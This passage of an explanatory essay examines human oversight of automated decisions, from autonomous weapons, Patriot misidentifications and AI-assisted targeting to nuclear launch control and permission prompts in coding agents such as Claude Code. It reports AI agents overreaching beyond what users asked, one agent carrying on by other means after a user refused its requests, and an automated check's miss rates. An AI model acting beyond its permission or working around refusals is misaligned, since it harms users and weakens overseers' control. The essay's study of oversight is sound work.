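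A Senate committee approved a bill in June that would write the review process into law, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require a way to stop each weapon and a central record of failures and near misses. The record would help the Pentagon estimate how often these weapons err, which is hard to learn from tests alone. But the same year's budget request proposed cutting the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

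### The talks on a treaty

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", while the United States has long preferred the term "judgement". A draft under discussion in March 2026 combined the two in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states wanted to make that binding throughout a weapon's life, but that views were sharply divided.

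Meaningful control would not necessarily require a person to approve every shot. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area and duration. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* repeats its concern that users probably won't know who or what an autonomous weapon will hit. Under the ICRC's proposal, the radar-hunting drone might be legal, but a drone that hunts for soldiers would be banned.

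On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia alone. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led those who wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. In a 2022 paper, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly, by features such as being impossible to stop once launched. Such a ban would probably leave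 most weapons now in development legal.

An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the group's previous text, from September, had already affirmed the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people. States seem willing to accept the phrase "meaningful human control" as long as it creates no specific obligations.

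### The Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, uses software to classify the objects its radar detects. It can fire automatically or wait for its crew to give the order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British board of inquiry's 2004 report, the crew of a Patriot battery saw a symbol on their screens for a missile heading straight at them, of a type that homes in on radars (an anti-radiation missile). They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

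The crew made the final decision, but nearly all the information they had was misleading. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course, but waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

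On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only that it should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the officer had unknowingly made the final decision to fire.

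The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries. If every battery had tracked every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. One mistake per million would have produced two or three false targets, so even a very accurate classifier could have caused these deaths.

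The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. If Scharre's account is right, that would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because the officer didn't want to fire. It is less clear that more control would have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down were already in control and needed better information.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, software from the company Palantir, uses AI to sort through imagery and other intelligence and help military staff choose targets. It doesn't fire weapons. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

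Press reports citing US officials blame the deaths on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human may well have made the decision, but we don't know how carefully.

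A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all, and finding an error took five minutes on average, the officer would have had a 25% chance of catching a given error, by Lijo's formula. Ten officers dividing the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each and a 94% chance. An army can therefore keep up its catch rate by adding reviewers, but the rate will fall if software proposes targets faster and the number of reviewers stays the same. Without the Pentagon's findings, we don't know how many people reviewed the targets in Iran or how long they took.

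More time also doesn't help if the error isn't visible in the file. Planners can prepare targets months before a war, which gives them plenty of time but lets the information go out of date. An officer who studies an old satellite picture for an hour will still see only what was there when it was taken. The useful check is a new picture taken shortly before the strike, much like the payslips that Robodebt's caseworkers could ask for.

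Human review of targets is very valuable even if it catches few errors. Suppose 2 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors but also wrongly reject 2% of the valid targets. They would prevent about one wrongful strike and hold back about 20 legitimate ones. Review would then cause more errors than it prevents, but those errors are usually easier to correct. The army can usually strike a fixed building the next day, after checking it again, but it cannot undo an attack on a school. The case for review is weaker when the target is a missile launcher that will move or fire within minutes.

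The strictest American rules probably don't apply to software like Maven. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, and it classes a missile as only semi-autonomous if a person selected the target, even if software suggested it. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would at least bring the software that proposes targets within the directive's review.

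### Arguments for and against a human decision

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people and states. If an autonomous weapon attacks a wedding, its commander may not have intended that and its programmers may not have foreseen it, so a court might find nobody guilty of a war crime. A person who approved the target is easier to hold responsible, but if they had no way of knowing better, they are only a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 instead makes whoever authorises or operates a weapon responsible for using it with appropriate care. This works better against a commander who ignored a known fault than against one whose weapon had passed every test.

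Others object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, as they do to machines that sentence criminals. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, said in August that some decisions must always remain with humans, "none more than the decision of taking or not a human life", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). If the objection is that a machine doesn't consider its victims as individuals, it may also apply to much ordinary warfare, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't do so either.

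A person can also refuse an order. A government that wants its army to fire on a crowd has to worry that some soldiers won't do it, but autonomous weapons would remove that worry. Making the weapons more accurate doesn't answer this argument, because the danger is that they would carry out a terrible order perfectly. But soldiers often obey such orders too, and some commit atrocities that nobody ordered, out of fear or revenge. Refusal is probably most useful when a crime needs thousands of people to cooperate, and least useful when one officer approves a list of targets.

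The main argument against requiring approval is that it can be too slow. Suppose 50 drones will reach a ship within a minute. An operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve 12, and the other 38 get through. The directive's defensive exception lets one human decision cover the whole attack. This is easier to justify than letting a drone hunt for people in a town, because the incoming drones have nobody on board and there are usually few civilians in the air around a warship. But defensive fire can still hit a crewed aircraft, as it did when a battery trying to defend itself shot down the Tornado.

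A drone that needs permission by radio to attack can't do so once the enemy jams the signal, and the Congressional Research Service gives this as a reason for wanting autonomous weapons. An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by selecting a target first and letting the drone complete its approach alone, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. That doesn't work if the target appears after the link is lost.

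The United States also argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and targeting could hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If that is right, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths. But public evidence from combat is scarce, and automated systems should be compared with a human who has good sensors and enough time. Precision also protects civilians only if the weapon is aimed at the right target.

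### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. In June, Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026) reported that a federal judge had temporarily blocked both that label and an order that had stopped government agencies from using Anthropic's products.

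In public, the two sides held similar positions on the weapons themselves. Amodei said in February that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. They mostly disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how to use lawful force, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles may be used in.

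But "any lawful use" would have given Anthropic no assurance that a human would decide. American policy already permits fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. A supplier may also know better than its customer where its model fails. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, however, the June presidential memorandum that ordered the new directive also prevents AI companies from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns. A company that wants limits now has to get them before it signs the contract.

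Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, as Amodei stated it, would disappear once models became reliable enough. If a human makes the final decision, as Amodei said, the objection also would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because the contract term applied only to weapons that act without a human.

### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The agreement with China is a political statement with no means of verification, but military rivals rarely agree on any limit to automation. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission recommended in September 2025 that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The Senate committee's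 draft law would forbid the US military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The case for a human is stronger here partly because an alarm is far more likely to be false than real. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm only once in ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one. A machine that launched whenever the alarm sounded would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

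In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, since sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning. Petrov didn't have the authority to launch, so we can't be sure what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But he caught the error by using knowledge of how a war might begin, which wasn't built into the system. Engineers could program his rule into a machine, but only after somebody had thought of it.

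Nobody could properly test a machine that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A bank can estimate its loan model's error rate by auditing hundreds of loans, but there are no records of nuclear missile attacks to test a launch system on, and simulations contain only the situations their designers imagined.

Waiting to be sure is also less dangerous for a country with nuclear missiles on submarines than for a Patriot crew, because the country can still retaliate after an attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles might leave American leaders too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system. Their worry is reasonable, since an attack could kill the people who are supposed to decide. But submarines and a clear line of succession address much of it without the risk of a machine launching in error.

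Rivals also have more reason to agree to require human approval for nuclear launches than for shots at drones. A navy that requires a person to approve every shot at a drone swarm may lose a ship, whether or not its enemy follows the same rule. But each country is safer if a software fault can't launch the other's nuclear missiles.

Keeping a human in charge of the launch does not ensure that the person can know enough to make a sound decision. An American president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning. If AI has interpreted the sensor data and prepared the options, the president may be no better able to find a mistake than the crew that shot down the Tornado. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left the ban out of its draft.

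## Coding agents that ask for permission

Programmers who work with AI agents make much smaller decisions than military officers who approve targets, but they may make hundreds a day. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for most of these approvals by default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, an automated check had stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than people had.

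### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run software on someone's computer. Suppose a user asks one to fix a payment page that shows the wrong total. The model picks a step, such as opening a file, and the program around it carries out the step and returns the result to the model. The model might then change a line, run the tests, and try again if one fails. A long session can involve hundreds of steps. The agent works with the user's access rights, so it can usually delete anything the user can.

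Before a coding agent runs a command, the program shows the command to the user in a permission prompt and waits for approval. The user is therefore in the loop for each command, but may not understand what they are approving.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. People tend to report disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so these figures don't show how often review fails. They do suggest that it can fail because people stop reading the prompts or because the prompts don't tell them enough.

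### Claude Code replaces most prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and operating system command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were approving 93% of these requests by March 2026. The company blamed approval fatigue, which makes people stop paying close attention. Some users had switched the prompts off, which left them with no protection.

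Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with checks by a second AI model. The agent can read files and edit the user's project without review, since the user can look over the edits later. The second model checks riskier actions against what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

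A user who watches the agent in auto mode is on the loop. If the user goes to lunch, no one is overseeing the individual steps. If the program then calls the user back after three blocked actions, they must judge a difficult case without having followed the work, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans since 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

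### What a 97% approval rate means

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they were approving commands without checking them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them.

Other evidence suggests carelessness. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true share of careful readers is probably lower, because people tend to overstate their own good habits. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point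 of working faster.

Users treated plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval before starting work. People who click through commands may therefore read plans with some care. But users often reject a plan simply because they want something different, so this figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

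Anthropic planted an error to measure how often people would catch it, as researchers did with the mammograms. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

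The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same set. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review of every command to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers were less likely to catch commands the check missed (5%) than those it also caught (about 15%).

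Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains much of this decline, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Regular breaks might restore their attention, but these figures suggest they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

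The testers worked in a test environment, so they risked none of their own work. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their work. Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

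### How often the check is wrong

False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in that experiment. In March, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. Anthropic also tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

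Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, and 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the check would stop about eight of the 10 and block about 40 harmless ones. A user who performed like the testers would stop one or two of the dangerous commands and, at five seconds a prompt, spend about 14 hours answering. The 40 false alarms are a minor problem by comparison, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

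Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode sessions triggered more flags for trivial reasons, their percentage would be lower even if just as much serious harm occurred.

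The independent developer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but an agent with less access can do less work.

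Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

### A study in which people did better

People did much better in a simulation described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised an AI assistant through an imaginary day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

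Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The remaining participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and using private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Seconds spent |
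|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

Approving each action blocked more overreach than setting rules, and at least as much as automated review. After adjustment, the difference from rules was 20 percentage points for individual approval and about 15 for automated review, but the second difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

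The rules did badly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. That is 67%, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, though the reason can't be determined from the study. Some firmer rules would have blocked only overreach. For example, every use of private information that day was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it.

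These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the two automated reviewers had different powers. Claude Code's check blocks actions that it rates too risky, while Yan's reviewer could only refer actions it was uncertain about to the participant. In this threshold review, it referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

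It is harder to say why Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreach when Anthropic's testers blocked few dangerous commands. Frequency may be one reason, since people tend to miss rare events. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers met only one planted command. It may also have helped that Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including any recipient or amount of money, and that the study took only about 11 minutes.

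Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many travellers would welcome the call. The study also used no real money or data. It shows that people can exercise some control over a short list of actions they understand, which is very different from reviewing hundreds of technical commands.

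Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, although those with rules blocked the least. If a company asks its customers whether they feel in control, they could therefore say yes even when the safeguard is weak.

### When oversight wears down the overseer

Anthropic measured a decline within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes users' skills over months or years, as happened to Bainbridge's operators.

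Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the agents could lead users to review plans even less carefully. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval, so a plan that a tired user approves without reading counts as a success. Training could then favour confident plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't report observing it, but it's a good reason not to treat a click on "approve" as proof that the user was satisfied. Salerno and colleagues make a similar point about tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals.

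Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the software and the workplace. The software could have users record their own view first, much as Google suggested in 2019, and group related changes so that users review them together. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training. This would make Anthropic's experiment a routine test, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse this form of surveillance.

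Separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval is the remedy that fits coding agents least well, because the person at the prompt is usually the one who wants the task finished, often before a deadline. A company can still have someone else review the finished work. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer stopped a harmful contribution that an AI agent had made to a real software project.

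Some of these remedies take up the time people hoped to save by using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. A programmer working alone can choose a tool without the extra steps, so the remedies seem more practical for employers who can require them.

### Fewer decisions about larger things

The evidence favours asking people far less often, and about things they can judge. A user may not know what an obscure command does, but they know whether they wanted a new payment page or only a corrected total. If the agent shows them a plan before it starts work, they can check this while changes are still easy to make.

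It also gives them a clearer way to say no. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on with the task by other means, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Someone who rejects a single command may be objecting to that command or to the whole approach, and a prompt about one command doesn't let them say which.

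Approving a plan isn't enough, because the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The individual steps still need to be checked, and according to Anthropic's figures, an automated check does that better than a user who clicks through prompts.

Steps that nobody can undo deserve separate treatment. A user can inspect an agent's change to a file and restore the original if the computer keeps the old version, but can't take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and it asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tests, and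 the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed less input from users, and the agents succeeded as often as before.

Asking only about commands that can't be undone makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose a session has 200 commands, three of them irreversible, and a user takes 30 seconds on average to spot what is wrong with a bad command. By Lijo's formula, a user who spends five seconds on each command has about a 15% chance of catching any given error, and the whole review takes almost 17 minutes. If the program asks only about the three irreversible commands, the user can spend two minutes on each and have a 98% chance of catching an error there. That takes six minutes and leaves more than ten to review the plan and the finished work.

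This works only if the program can tell which steps are irreversible and the user spends the two minutes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could reverse an action and how. That would help people decide when to slow down. Of the practitioners who answered their permission questions, 76.6% said they already took more care over requests to write, delete or gain wider access. It would also make Anthropic's advice about production systems more realistic, because a person is more likely to examine a change to a live system if it's one of three requests that day than if it's the two-hundredth.

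Experienced users let Claude Code work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. But people who approve fewer commands may have more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a project. If colleagues spend the same total number of hours on review, each pull request gets about a fifth less time.
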